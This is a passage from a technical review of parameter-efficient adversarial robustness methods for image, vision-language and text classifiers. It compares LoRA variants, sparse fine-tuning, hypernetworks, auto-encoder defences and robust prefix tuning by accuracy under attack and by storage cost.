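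The results on clean data raise further doubts. Ji and colleagues claim that AdvLoRA surpasses every baseline there, but in their table it scores 79.92%, below LoRA at 80.02% and a trained final layer at 80.86%. Full fine-tuning scores 71.65% in the same table, lower than its score on attacked images from either image dataset, even though an attack shouldn't help a model find the right caption. The attack limit was also only 1/255. AdvLoRA's starting values are worth trying, but these experiments don't establish that a low-rank module beats a full copy.

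*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvCLIP-LoRA, which fine-tunes CLIP on very small training sets. It adds rank-2 modules to the weight matrices of both encoders and trains only A and B, using the usual min-max objective. Each training step updates the perturbation δ a chosen number of times, τ, and then updates A and B once. Unlike text prompts, the modules can alter the image features, so the method doesn't depend on an image encoder that is already robust. If every attention and feed-forward matrix in the ViT-B/16 version gets a module, the modules contain roughly 0.55 million values in total, or 2.2 MB.

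These are the results on ImageNet.

| Training images per class | Method | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LoRA, ordinary training | 70.24% | 4.73% |
| 1 | AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 1 | 56.02% | 17.10% |
| 1 | AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 10 | 42.88% | 22.38% |
| 16 | LoRA, ordinary training | 73.41% | 5.51% |
| 16 | AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 1 | 72.03% | 30.24% |
| 16 | AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 10 | 67.00% | 57.56% |

With one image per class, gaining robustness greatly reduces clean accuracy. The tradeoff is much better with sixteen images per class, where a single perturbation update per step raised robust accuracy by an average of 29 points across eight datasets and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point.

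The PGD attack in these tests had a limit of 2, apparently in pixel levels, compared with the usual 8. The main experiments include neither AutoAttack nor full adversarial fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much of a full copy's robustness the modules keep. The training attack, as Ghiasvand and colleagues write it, is also unusual because it averages the gradient over a batch and updates one perturbation for all the images in it, whereas the test attack builds a separate perturbation for each image. They prove that the training algorithm converges, but the proof assumes that the loss has a single peak as the perturbation varies, which isn't generally true of deep networks.

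AutoLoRa, which Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli introduced in 2023, still updates all the model's parameters, according to Ji and colleagues, so a hundred tasks would need a hundred full copies. Its low-rank branch is an aid to training, which Yuan and colleagues describe as separating the features of clean images from those of attacked ones. The paper's subtitle calls the method "parameter-free", which presumably refers to training settings that nobody has to choose by hand. A method with LoRA in its name counts as a small module only if W stays frozen.

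### Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning

A module can also consist of some of the backbone's own weights. Wang and colleagues found that 5% of ViT-B's weights receive 67.7% of the adversarial gradient, and they based Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT) on this finding.

1. Start from an ordinary pretrained model and run adversarial training for one pass over the task's data.
2. During this pass, give each weight a score equal to the average absolute size of its gradient on attacked images.
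3. Select the 5% of weights with the highest scores. The search covers the attention and feed-forward matrices only.
4. Fix this selection as a mask m, with 1 for each selected weight and 0 for every other.
5. Run adversarial training and change only the selected weights.

The update in the last step is

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^{t}-\eta\left(m\odot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{t})\right)$$

where θ stands for the weights and L<sub>adv</sub> for the adversarial loss. The network keeps its original structure, and the method works with any adversarial loss. On ViT-B, Wang and colleagues count 3.1 million selected weights, or 3.6% of the model. Five per cent of the matrices they list would be about 4.2 million, and they don't explain the difference.

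SAFT was compared with full fine-tuning and several low-rank methods on CIFAR-10. DoRA is a version of LoRA that also trains the magnitude of each column of the weight matrix.

| Method, ViT-B | Values trained | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.16% |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 41.58% | 38.63% |
| FullLoRA | 4.8 million | 79.59% | 41.79% | 39.07% |
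| DoRA | 4.8 million | 80.16% | 43.18% | 40.29% |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 44.41% | 41.61% |

SAFT is more fairly described as nearly equal to full fine-tuning than as better. It beat full fine-tuning by 0.45 points under AutoAttack, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights reduces overfitting to the training attacks. That is plausible, but the margin is small and they report no repeated runs for it. In their other AutoAttack tests, SAFT trailed full fine-tuning by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100, 0.6 on TinyImageNet, 2.1 with ViT-S and 2.7 with Swin-B. With the MART loss, which gave the most robust ViT-B in the study, full fine-tuning reached 44.73% and SAFT 40.50%.

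To find out whether the choice of weights matters, they trained four models that each updated a different 5%.

| Rule for selecting the weights | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.32% | 11.92% |
| Largest pretrained weights | 38.32% | 22.18% |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33% | 25.36% |
| Largest gradients on attacked images | 82.55% | 44.41% |

The last two selections have about 31% of their weights in common, but their robust accuracy differs by 19 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the selected weights matter specifically for robustness. They also found that selecting weights with different attacks gives mostly the same set, with overlaps of 83% to 92%.

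The four models had the same training schedule, however, and this favours the winning rule. To a first approximation, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by

$$\eta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{mask}}g_i^2$$

where g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of weight i. Choosing the weights with the largest adversarial gradients makes this sum as large as possible. A random 5% would contain about 5% of the total, so it would need a learning rate at least 13 times higher to make the same initial progress. Its clean accuracy of 52.32%, very low for CIFAR-10, suggests that it learned too slowly. The comparison shows that SAFT selects weights that train quickly under a standard schedule, which is useful in practice. It doesn't show that other weights couldn't do the job if they had a learning rate of their own.

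The mask also goes out of date. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores during training, the new selection shared 95.65% of its weights with the original mask after one pass but only 55.73% after ten, and stayed near that level for the rest of training. Two random selections would share about 5%. For most of training, the method therefore freezes over two-fifths of the weights with the largest gradients. SAFT still does well, which is another sign that no particular set of weights is indispensable. Selecting new weights during training might help, but they haven't tried it. It would also enlarge the module, which would have to store every weight that had ever changed.

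### Is the robust update sparse or low-rank?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the part of the parameter space that matters for robustness is "sparse rather than low-rank". They base this on SAFT's lead over the low-rank methods, especially on TinyImageNet, where LoRA scored 4.89% under AutoAttack, SAFT 14.34% and full fine-tuning 14.92%.

A weight update can be both sparse and low-rank, but the number of weights it changes is a poor guide to its rank. For example, five per cent of a 768-by-768 matrix is about 29,500 weights. If the changed weights fill 38 complete rows, the update has a rank of at most 38. If they are scattered, its rank could be as high as 768.

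A direct test would start from the full update ΔW of a conventionally fine-tuned robust model, and ask how much of it each form could capture with the same number of values. For a 768-by-768 matrix at rank 32, the two fractions to compare are

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_{32}^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\text{sum of the 49,152 largest }\Delta W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}\Delta W_{ij}^2}$$

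where the σ<sub>i</sub> are the singular values of ΔW, from largest to smallest. Wang and colleagues report neither. The concentration of gradients is not a substitute, because their score adds up absolute values. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign gets a high score even if it ends up where it started.

Their evidence against LoRA also depends on how well they trained it. They give a single learning rate, 0.04, and mention no separate one for LoRA, although Yuan and colleagues, in the FullLoRA study, used a rate 50 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. LoRA's clean accuracy also suggests that it was poorly trained in the SAFT study, where it was 5.5 points below that of full fine-tuning, whereas in the FullLoRA study it was slightly above. On TinyImageNet, Yuan and colleagues got 18.42% with LoRA and 22.07% with full fine-tuning, so low rank does not make LoRA's collapse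 on that dataset inevitable.

In the FullLoRA study, doubling LoRA's rank from 32 to 64 gained 0.18 points and still left it more than a point behind full fine-tuning, which suggests that rank is not the main limit.

DoRA's result suggests that low-rank modules may mostly lack a parameter-efficient way to rescale features. DoRA changes the magnitude of every column of W, which takes only one number per column but is generally a high-rank change. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count it among the methods that the low-rank constraint holds back. In their tests, adding these magnitudes to LoRA raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points. This fits the observation by Yuan and colleagues that normalisation scales differ between ordinary and robust models. If that is the main problem, the remedy would be a few thousand scale factors per layer rather than a switch to sparse updates.

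SAFT came close to full fine-tuning on three datasets and three transformers under standard adversarial training, so a sparse update can be enough. It is still unknown whether LoRA would match SAFT with a well-chosen learning rate.

### The disk size of a sparse module

A count of trained values understates the size of a sparse module, because the file must also store each value's position. SAFT's 3.1 million values take 12.4 MB as 32-bit numbers. The simplest way to store the positions, as one more 32-bit number per value, doubles that to 24.8 MB. FullLoRA has more values, 4.85 million, but takes only 19.4 MB because the shapes of its matrices determine each value's position.

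The positions of the selected weights compress well. One method stores one bit for each of the 85 million weights in the search, set to 1 if the weight is in the mask. Storing the gap from each selected weight to the next takes less space. The average gap is about 27, so nearly every gap fits in 8 bits if the selected weights are spread fairly evenly. The sizes below are calculated from the published counts for ViT-B, and the last column includes the backbone.

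| Module | Values | Positions | Total per task | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 19.4 MB | none | 19.4 MB | 2.3 GB |
| SAFT, 32-bit positions | 12.4 MB | 12.4 MB | 24.8 MB | 2.8 GB |
| SAFT, one bit per searched weight | 12.4 MB | 10.6 MB | 23.0 MB | 2.6 GB |
| SAFT, 8-bit gaps | 12.4 MB | 3.1 MB | 15.5 MB | 1.9 GB |
| SAFT, one mask for all tasks | 12.4 MB | stored once | 12.4 MB | 1.6 GB |

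With 8-bit gaps, SAFT's module is about a fifth smaller than FullLoRA's. The advantage would nearly disappear if both used 16-bit values (9.3 MB for SAFT and 9.7 MB for FullLoRA), because SAFT's stored positions wouldn't shrink. Sharing one mask across tasks would save the most, but it assumes that different tasks need roughly the same weights. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between attacks, not between tasks.

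Shrinking the mask is a more promising way to save space. When Wang and colleagues selected 1% of the weights instead of 5%, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 41.61% to 40.82%, within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning. If the number of values falls in proportion, the module would have about 0.62 million values and, with compressed positions, take up roughly 3.2 MB, about the same as an ADAPT prefix module. So far this result comes from one backbone and one dataset, CIFAR-10, which is the easiest of the three they used.

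## Defences shared by several tasks

The prompts, prefixes and weight updates above are trained separately for each task, on that task's own images. If tasks could share a defence, an operator might store less per task and repeat less adversarial training. Researchers have tried generating or switching small modules, placing one robust component in front of a frozen model, and making a whole model robust once for later reuse. In several of these studies, though, "task" refers to a training method or a type of attack, not a new dataset.

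### HyperAT: one network that generates many modules

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*, use one to produce LoRA modules. Their method, HyperAT, starts from three trained vectors, which identify the training method, the layer and the position within the layer. A small network combines these into a single vector ν, and two trained matrices turn ν into the thin matrices of a LoRA module:

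$$A=W^{A}\nu,\qquad B=W^{B}\nu$$

Training then goes as follows.

1. For each batch, pick one of four methods at random: standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART or DKL, which refines the divergence penalty that TRADES uses.
2. Generate that method's LoRA modules and attack the model with the modules in place.
3. Compute that method's loss and update the hypernetwork and its input vectors, leaving most of the backbone fixed.
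4. After training, generate the modules for all four methods and average them into one set.

With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the merged modules reached 50.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.55% for standard full adversarial fine-tuning. HyperAT trained 18.26 million parameters, about a fifth as many as full fine-tuning. The next table lists the AutoAttack results by training method.

| Training method | Full fine-tuning | Separate LoRA | HyperAT's module |
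|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.55% | 47.25% | 49.15% |
| MART | 47.15% | 47.18% | 49.49% |
| TRADES | 48.09% | 49.07% | 49.85% |
| DKL | 49.21% | 50.40% | 50.21% |
| All four, merged | – | 46.70% | 50.29% |

HyperAT's lead over standard full fine-tuning may come more from the choice of loss than from the hypernetwork. A separate LoRA module trained with DKL did just as well, with about half as many trained values. The 0.11-point gap between them is smaller than the sampling error, which is about half a point on 10,000 test images. On the larger ViT-L, full fine-tuning with DKL scored 51.13% and HyperAT 50.87%.

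Sharing a hypernetwork seems to help the weaker methods, whose modules gained about two points over separate LoRA modules. It also allows the modules to be combined by averaging. Averaging HyperAT's modules kept their robustness and raised clean accuracy to 85.54%, from 83.0% for the DKL module, whereas averaging four separately trained LoRA modules gave lower robust accuracy than any of the four had alone.

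Lv and colleagues also claim that their method saves storage, because one hypernetwork could generate hundreds or even thousands of modules for different downstream tasks. The hypernetwork's 18.26 million values take 73 MB, nearly four times as much as a FullLoRA module, so it would save storage only beyond about four tasks. For a hundred tasks, the backbone and hypernetwork would in theory take 0.42 GB plus the heads, compared with 2.3 GB for the backbone and separate low-rank modules.

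No experiment tests this claim. Lv and colleagues trained a separate hypernetwork for each of their three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, and each hypernetwork covered four losses on the same images and labels. Those losses probably require similar changes to the backbone, which makes the changes easy to generate together. Classifying traffic signs and classifying skin lesions may require quite different changes.

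The training procedure would also be hard to extend. With four methods, each receives about a quarter of the updates, but with a hundred tasks each would receive about 1%, so training would have to be much longer to give each task as many updates. The operator would need the data for all the tasks at once, and updating the hypernetwork for a new customer would change every existing customer's modules. Freezing the hypernetwork and training only a new input vector would avoid this, but Lv and colleagues don't try it.

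Some values would probably also stay outside the hypernetwork. Moving from CIFAR-10 to the larger images of Imagenette adds 0.66 million trained values to both HyperAT and full fine-tuning. A larger patch embedding and more position vectors would add almost exactly that many, so HyperAT appears to train these parts directly, and each task would need its own.

Someone with a single dataset doesn't need to keep the hypernetwork, because the merged result is an ordinary low-rank module. At the stated rank of 16, this module could have as few as 2.4 million values. However, Lv and colleagues report 9.36 million for plain LoRA, which would fit a rank of about 64, so the real size is uncertain.

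### A single vector that switches the model's behaviour

A much smaller switch can work if the backbone has learned to respond to it. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, gave a ViT-B two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for attacked images. All other weights, ψ, serve both. With φ<sub>clean</sub> and φ<sub>adv</sub> for the two tokens, the training loss is

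$$\alpha L\left(f(x;\psi,\phi_{\text{clean}}),y\right)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\left(f(x+\delta;\psi,\phi_{\text{adv}}),y\right)$$

The whole network was trained from random weights on ImageNet, using two-step attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255. These results are for equal weights on the two terms and a 40-step test attack.

| Training | Token in use | Clean | PGD-40 |
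|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Single | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Clean and attacked images | Single | 82.37% | 0% |
| Clean and attacked images | Clean | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Clean and attacked images | Adversarial | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Swapping in the extra token, which has only 768 values, lets a model with no robustness withstand the attack on half the images. The token works much like a one-vector prompt, because this model's head uses the average of the patch vectors and not the token's own output. On an ordinary frozen backbone, a trained prompt and head reached only about 15% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The difference comes from the 86 million shared weights, which were adversarially trained throughout in this model.

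Sharing reduces robustness. The best version, which put slightly more weight on attacked images, scored 49.55% under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack, compared with 54.15% for a network trained only on attacked images.

The operator avoids keeping a second model copy for trusted inputs, but a new dataset still requires a new network. Rebuffi and colleagues trained separate networks for seven other datasets, from handwritten digits to satellite images, and report only their clean accuracy. The operator must also know which inputs an attacker could have altered, because the clean token offers no protection. Averaging the two tokens removes the need to choose between them and gives a single model with intermediate clean and robust accuracy. Averaging two independently trained networks ruined both accuracies. Similarly, averaging separate LoRA modules lowered robustness in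 the HyperAT study.

### Hypernetworks for several kinds of perturbation

Most of the results so far are for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ<sub>∞</sub>). Other attacks limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation (ℓ<sub>2</sub>) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ<sub>1</sub>). A model that resists one kind of attack often fails against another. Keeping a separate model for each kind triples the storage, and *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem.

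The method trains one small hypernetwork for each kind of perturbation. Each one generates nearly all the convolution weights of a ResNet-50 in blocks of 64 by 64 filters, using a trained vector for each block. At test time, all three generated networks classify the image, and the method keeps the prediction with the lowest entropy (the most confident one). The table gives CIFAR-10 results, and its first two rows show each specialist's results against its own kind of attack.

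| Model | Total weights | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | ℓ<sub>2</sub> | ℓ<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary specialists | 70.6 million | 42.80% | 63.96% | 78.11% |
| Three generated specialists | 4.9 million | 42.48% | 62.70% | 77.70% |
| Generated specialists, most confident prediction | 4.9 million | 40.33% | 60.28% | 68.13% |
| Best single model for all three | 23.6 million | 41.40% | 62.64% | 62.30% |

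The second row is the most relevant to storage. Each hypernetwork holds about 1.6 million values, and the ResNet-50 it generates is within 1.3 points of one with 23.5 million independent weights. At 6.5 MB, such a hypernetwork would be a compact way to store a robust model for a task, and it needs no shared backbone. Gong and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 and found similar overall accuracy on SVHN (a collection of photographed house numbers) and TinyImageNet, using separate hypernetworks for each dataset. The method therefore saves disk space by compressing each model, without sharing anything between datasets. It doesn't reduce computation, because the processor still has to run a full-sized ResNet-50, or three of them for each image if the kind of attack is unknown.

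Choosing the most confident prediction is a weak point. When Gong and colleagues added an ordinarily trained network to the three specialists, robust accuracy fell to nearly zero, presumably because that network was confidently wrong on attacked images. The ℓ<sub>1</sub> specialist is almost as vulnerable as that network to ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks, with 0.02% accuracy. An attacker who knows the selection rule could look for perturbations that make this specialist confidently wrong, so that the rule would select its answer. The published accuracies are hard to trust without a test against such an attack.

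### A robust auto-encoder in front of a frozen model

A defence can also clean up the image before the model receives it. An auto-encoder compresses an image into an internal code and reconstructs the image from it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, train one to produce nearly the same code for an image and its attacked version. Their method, CRoPD, saves computation by not running the large pretrained model during this training.

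1. Take the task's images, without labels, and attack each one with a single gradient-sign step that pushes its code away from the original.
2. Train the encoder f<sub>en</sub> and decoder f<sub>de</sub> to reconstruct clean images while keeping the codes stable under attack.
3. Freeze the auto-encoder, put it in front of the pretrained model, and train a head on labelled, unaltered images.

The loss in step 2 is

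$$\sum_x\ \|f_{\text{de}}(f_{\text{en}}(x))-x\|^2+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_{\text{con}}\left(f_{\text{en}}(x+\delta),f_{\text{en}}(x)\right)$$

where ℓ<sub>con</sub> is a contrastive loss. It falls when the codes of the clean and attacked versions point in the same direction, and when the codes of different images point in different directions. The second requirement matters, because an encoder that gave every image the same code would be perfectly stable and useless. Raising λ favours robustness over faithful reconstruction.

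The method comes with a guarantee. If the encoder compares each image with M others, the gap between the task's loss on attacked images and its loss on clean ones satisfies

$$L_{\text{adv}}-L_{\text{clean}}\le M_C\sqrt{2-2\tau\left(\ln(M+1)-L_{\text{con}}\right)}$$

Here L<sub>con</sub> is the average contrastive loss, τ is a constant in that loss, and M<sub>C</sub> is the greatest rate at which the task's loss can change as the code changes. A smaller contrastive loss therefore gives a tighter limit on the damage from an attack.

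The strength of this guarantee depends on M<sub>C</sub>, which Liu and colleagues don't measure. Any change in the code passes through the decoder and then the large pretrained model before it affects the task's loss. M<sub>C</sub> could be very large because the pretrained model is known to react strongly to small changes. The implementation also departs from the theorem, because the contrastive loss acts on a 128-number summary of the code, while the decoder takes the code itself as input. An attack could therefore change the code without changing the summary.

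The pretrained model in the experiments is a large vision transformer with about 300 million weights. The attacks correctly use gradients through the whole chain. The perturbation limit is 4/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets.

| Dataset | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.31% | 47.99% | 40.31% | 66.05% |
| Imagenette | 83.84% | 58.15% | 54.80% | 60.68% |
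| CIFAR-100 | 80.14% | 58.26% | 56.59% | 18.25% |
| SVHN | 99.78% | 95.81% | 95.22% | – |
| TinyImageNet | 65.84% | 22.16% | 18.73% | – |

Without the auto-encoder, the same frozen model had 91.56% clean accuracy and 1.19% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, so the auto-encoder clearly obstructs the attack. It is unclear how much real robustness it adds. AutoAttack should be at least as damaging as PGD-20, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26 points higher under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it was 38 points lower than under PGD-20. Both results suggest that at least one of the attacks was not working properly. On SVHN, even an auto-encoder that had never trained on attacked images scored 93.43% under PGD-10, more likely because the attack was weak than because the auto-encoder happened to defend against it.

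Until someone runs stronger attacks, the lower of the two scores is the safer estimate, which is at most 40% on CIFAR-10 and 18% on CIFAR-100. In the HyperAT study, full adversarial fine-tuning of the smaller ViT-B scored 48.55% on CIFAR-10 and 25.90% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues directly compared CRoPD with adversarial fine-tuning only on CIFAR-2, which consists of the aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. Under PGD-20, adversarial fine-tuning of the pretrained model scored 95.39%, and CRoPD scored 80.28%, or 87.03% when the head was also adversarially trained.

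CRoPD's standard recipe trains an auto-encoder for every task. The auto-encoder has 18 million values (72 MB) for small images and 83 million (332 MB) for Imagenette, while a FullLoRA module takes 19.4 MB. Some of the 18 million values may be unnecessary after training, since eight encoder layers of the stated width hold only about 3.5 million and the network that produces the 128-number summary is not used at test time. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole pretrained model on unaltered images, so each of those datasets needs its own full copy, which a frozen model was supposed to avoid.

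A single auto-encoder for all tasks would save far more, but the evidence that one can be shared is weak, even between two datasets of small photographs. In one experiment, the CIFAR-10 auto-encoder worked almost as well on CIFAR-100 as that dataset's own, with 55.16% accuracy under PGD-20. When the CIFAR-100 auto-encoder was used on CIFAR-10, however, accuracy fell from 40.31% to 10.84%. The successful transfer used the fully fine-tuned CIFAR-100 model and was not tested with AutoAttack, which had exposed the greatest weakness on CIFAR-100.

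Training a separate defence for each task also requires many images. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 14.33% with half of the CIFAR-10 training set and 8.43% with a tenth. A task with a few hundred images would probably gain little from its own defence.

### Denoisers and purifiers

A general-purpose denoiser needs no training on the task, so every task could share it and store only its own head. Liu and colleagues use one as a baseline, an auto-encoder made for the image generator Stable Diffusion. On Imagenette, its clean accuracy was 96.57%, and it slightly beat CRoPD under PGD-10, with 59.91%. But its accuracy fell to 45.31% under PGD-20 and 13.03% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, it reached only 7.70% under PGD-20. A denoiser that removes visible noise evidently doesn't remove a perturbation that the attacker has designed to survive it.

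Diffusion purifiers add enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then use a generative model to remove the noise in a series of steps. The same purifier can serve every task whose images resemble its training data, so each task again needs storage only for its head. Inference takes more compute, because each step is a pass through the denoising network. If one pass needs as much compute as the classifier and the purifier takes 50 steps, each prediction needs 51 times as much compute as the classifier alone. CRoPD needs far less, since it adds a single pass through a network with 6% as many weights as the pretrained model, or 28% for Imagenette.

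Randomised smoothing can turn a denoiser into a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. Each copy needs its own pass through the denoiser and classifier. The guarantee usually covers perturbations limited by their Euclidean length, not by the largest pixel change.

Long chains of random steps also make purifiers difficult to test. An attacker needs gradients through every step, averaged over the noise, and an evaluator who skips this will overestimate how well the defence works. For an operator who serves many requests, a purifier may save megabytes of storage but multiply the computation required.

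### Making the encoder robust once

The remaining option is to put the defence in the large shared model. In a CLIP-type model, a robust image encoder can protect many tasks to some degree without task-specific trained parameters.

TeCoA, the method behind the encoder used in several of the text-prompt studies above, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. It trains the encoder to match each attacked image to the text of its correct class, so it needs labels. FARE needs only images. If φ<sub>0</sub> is the original encoder and φ the one in training, it minimises

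$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|^2$$

so that the new encoder gives an attacked image the vector that the original gave the clean one. With δ set to zero, the same loss also keeps clean images close to their old vectors. The advantage for an operator with many tasks is that heads and other components built for the original encoder should continue to work after the swap. TeCoA gives no such assurance, because it ties the image vectors to the classes in its training set.

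In the prompt-tuning comparison by Chen and colleagues, adding a few kilobytes of trained text vectors per task nearly doubled a TeCoA encoder's robustness on that task's classes. This is a strong reason to store at least some parameters for each task.

Unlike the HyperAT and auto-encoder experiments, these tests covered many different datasets, including satellite images, flowers and textures. Similar evidence supports sharing a robust ImageNet backbone and storing only a separate head for each task. A Caltech256 head for Swin-B takes about 1 MB. Reusing a robust encoder is the best-tested way to share a defence across tasks whose data resemble the encoder's training data.

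### Learning a new task from clean examples

In-context learning could remove the need to train even a head for each task. A transformer receives a few labelled examples along with the image or text to classify, and works out the task from them without changing its weights. For a simplified model and an artificial family of tasks, Kumano (2026) shows in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that adversarial pretraining can make the model robust on tasks it has never encountered, using only clean examples of those tasks.

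Every task in this family has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An input is

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

where the vector a comes from a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. These are the same for all tasks. Only the rotation U changes, and the transformer has to infer its effect from the examples. During pretraining, the examples are clean and the attacker perturbs the input to be classified, within a Euclidean limit that is also fixed.

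If nobody attacks, the best classifier weights the rotated coordinates by Σ<sup>−1</sup>μ. Under attack, the best weights become

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ grows with the attack limit. Suppose that there are two coordinates, with means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 10, because the second coordinate is small but very consistent. An attacker who can move the input by 0.35 can easily reverse such a small signal. The best robust weights for this limit have τ of about 0.5 and come to 0.67 and 0.20, so the classifier now relies mainly on the coordinate that is harder to overturn.

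All tasks share μ, Σ and the attack limit, so they also share the correct τ. A transformer can learn τ once, in adversarial pretraining, and combine it with what it infers about a new rotation from the clean examples. Kumano proves that, with enough layers, one set of weights can do this for every task in the family, and that its robust error exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. The model needs one layer for each distinct variance among the directions in which μ has a component, so two would be enough in the example above. Ordinary pretraining cannot reach the same robustness, even with unlimited tasks and examples, but the robust model loses some clean accuracy and needs more examples to reach the same excess error.

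This result is stronger than an earlier one by Kumano and colleagues, which covered a single layer and bounded the average margin of the predictions instead of their accuracy. But the setting is much simpler than classifying photographs. The transformer has linear attention and no feed-forward blocks, and an "unseen task" is a rotated version of the training tasks with the same statistics and the same attacker. Real image tasks, such as classifying traffic signs and skin lesions, differ by more than a rotation.

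For each task, the operator stores the examples instead of a module. A hundred CIFAR-sized images take about 0.3 MB, less than an ADAPT prefix module. Kumano's model could need even less storage, because once the examples are fixed, its prediction is a linear function of the input and can be reproduced with one weight per input value. A standard transformer can't be simplified this way, so it would have to process the examples for each prediction or store its intermediate results for them.

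Kumano's guarantee also assumes that the attacker leaves the examples alone. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) examines attackers who alter some of the examples to control the answer. The experiments use eight-layer transformers that learn linear relationships from their input. Training these models on altered examples improved robustness, whether it was done from the start or after ordinary pretraining. If that result extends to larger models, a developer could add the defence to an existing in-context learner without repeating its pretraining, and it would cover every task that users later describe by example.

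## Text classifiers and language models

The attacks on images shift every pixel value by a small amount. An attacker can't do this to a sentence, because the smallest possible change is to replace, remove or add a whole character. This also makes the defender's job harder. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a trained vector, or embedding, for each one. The gradient shows which way an embedding must move to raise the loss, but the moved vector usually matches no token.

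Adversarial training for text handles this problem in two ways. The first is to list permitted edits, such as synonyms or typing errors, and train on the ones that raise the loss most. This produces real text, but finding the worst edit can take many runs of the model. The second is to perturb the embeddings directly, as PGD does with pixels, and train on vectors that don't correspond to any real text. This takes much less computation, but it protects against some real edits better than others. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) gives the example of "reactivate", a single token that splits into three fragments when two of its letters are swapped. In the paper's plots, most word edits left a sentence's embedding close to the original, while many character edits moved it well outside the region that small perturbations cover.

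### Robust prefix tuning

Yang and Liu (2022) raised an early version of the storage objection in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*. They used GPT-2 medium, a language model with 345 million weights. A trained prefix for this model takes 2 MB on disk, while a fully fine-tuned copy takes 725 MB. Most existing defences changed the language model or added a separate attack detector, and Yang and Liu wrote that this "will inevitably hamper the modularity of prefix-tuning". Their own defence is applied at inference and leaves the model and the trained prefix unchanged.

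1. Train an ordinary prefix of ten vectors per layer. Run the training texts through the model and, for each correctly classified one, record the activations (intermediate values) at the position where the model produces the label.
2. In each of the three lowest layers, find the main directions in which these activations vary. The matrix Q<sup>(j)</sup> projects any activation in layer j onto them.
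3. For each batch of new texts, add an extra prefix to the trained one and tune it for five or ten steps to minimise

$$\sum_{j}\left\|H^{(j)}\left(I-Q^{(j)}\right)\right\|$$

Here H<sup>(j)</sup> is the batch's activations in layer j, so the expression measures how much of those activations lies outside the directions typical of correct classifications. The tuning needs no labels.

The projection matrices take another 12 MB per task, six times as much as the prefix. A hundred tasks then need about 2.1 GB, including the backbone, compared with 72.5 GB for full copies. The operator could reduce this by storing only the main directions and recomputing Q from them.

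Yang and Liu used three datasets and five attacks. SST-2 contains positive and negative film reviews, AG's News contains news articles on four topics, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Among the attacks, PWWS replaces words, VIPER replaces characters with lookalikes, SCPN paraphrases the sentence, TextBugger changes both words and characters, and universal triggers put the same few tokens in front of every text. The table gives accuracy in per cent for an ordinary prefix, with and without the extra tuning.

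| Dataset (score from guessing) | Extra tuning | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50) | No | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| SST-2 (50) | Yes | 92.59 | 50.36 | 44.65 | 58.54 | 46.68 | 85.72 |
| AG's News (25) | No | 86.42 | 43.00 | 24.55 | 43.20 | 43.22 | 52.20 |
| AG's News (25) | Yes | 86.50 | 53.91 | 24.93 | 48.38 | 51.79 | 76.47 |
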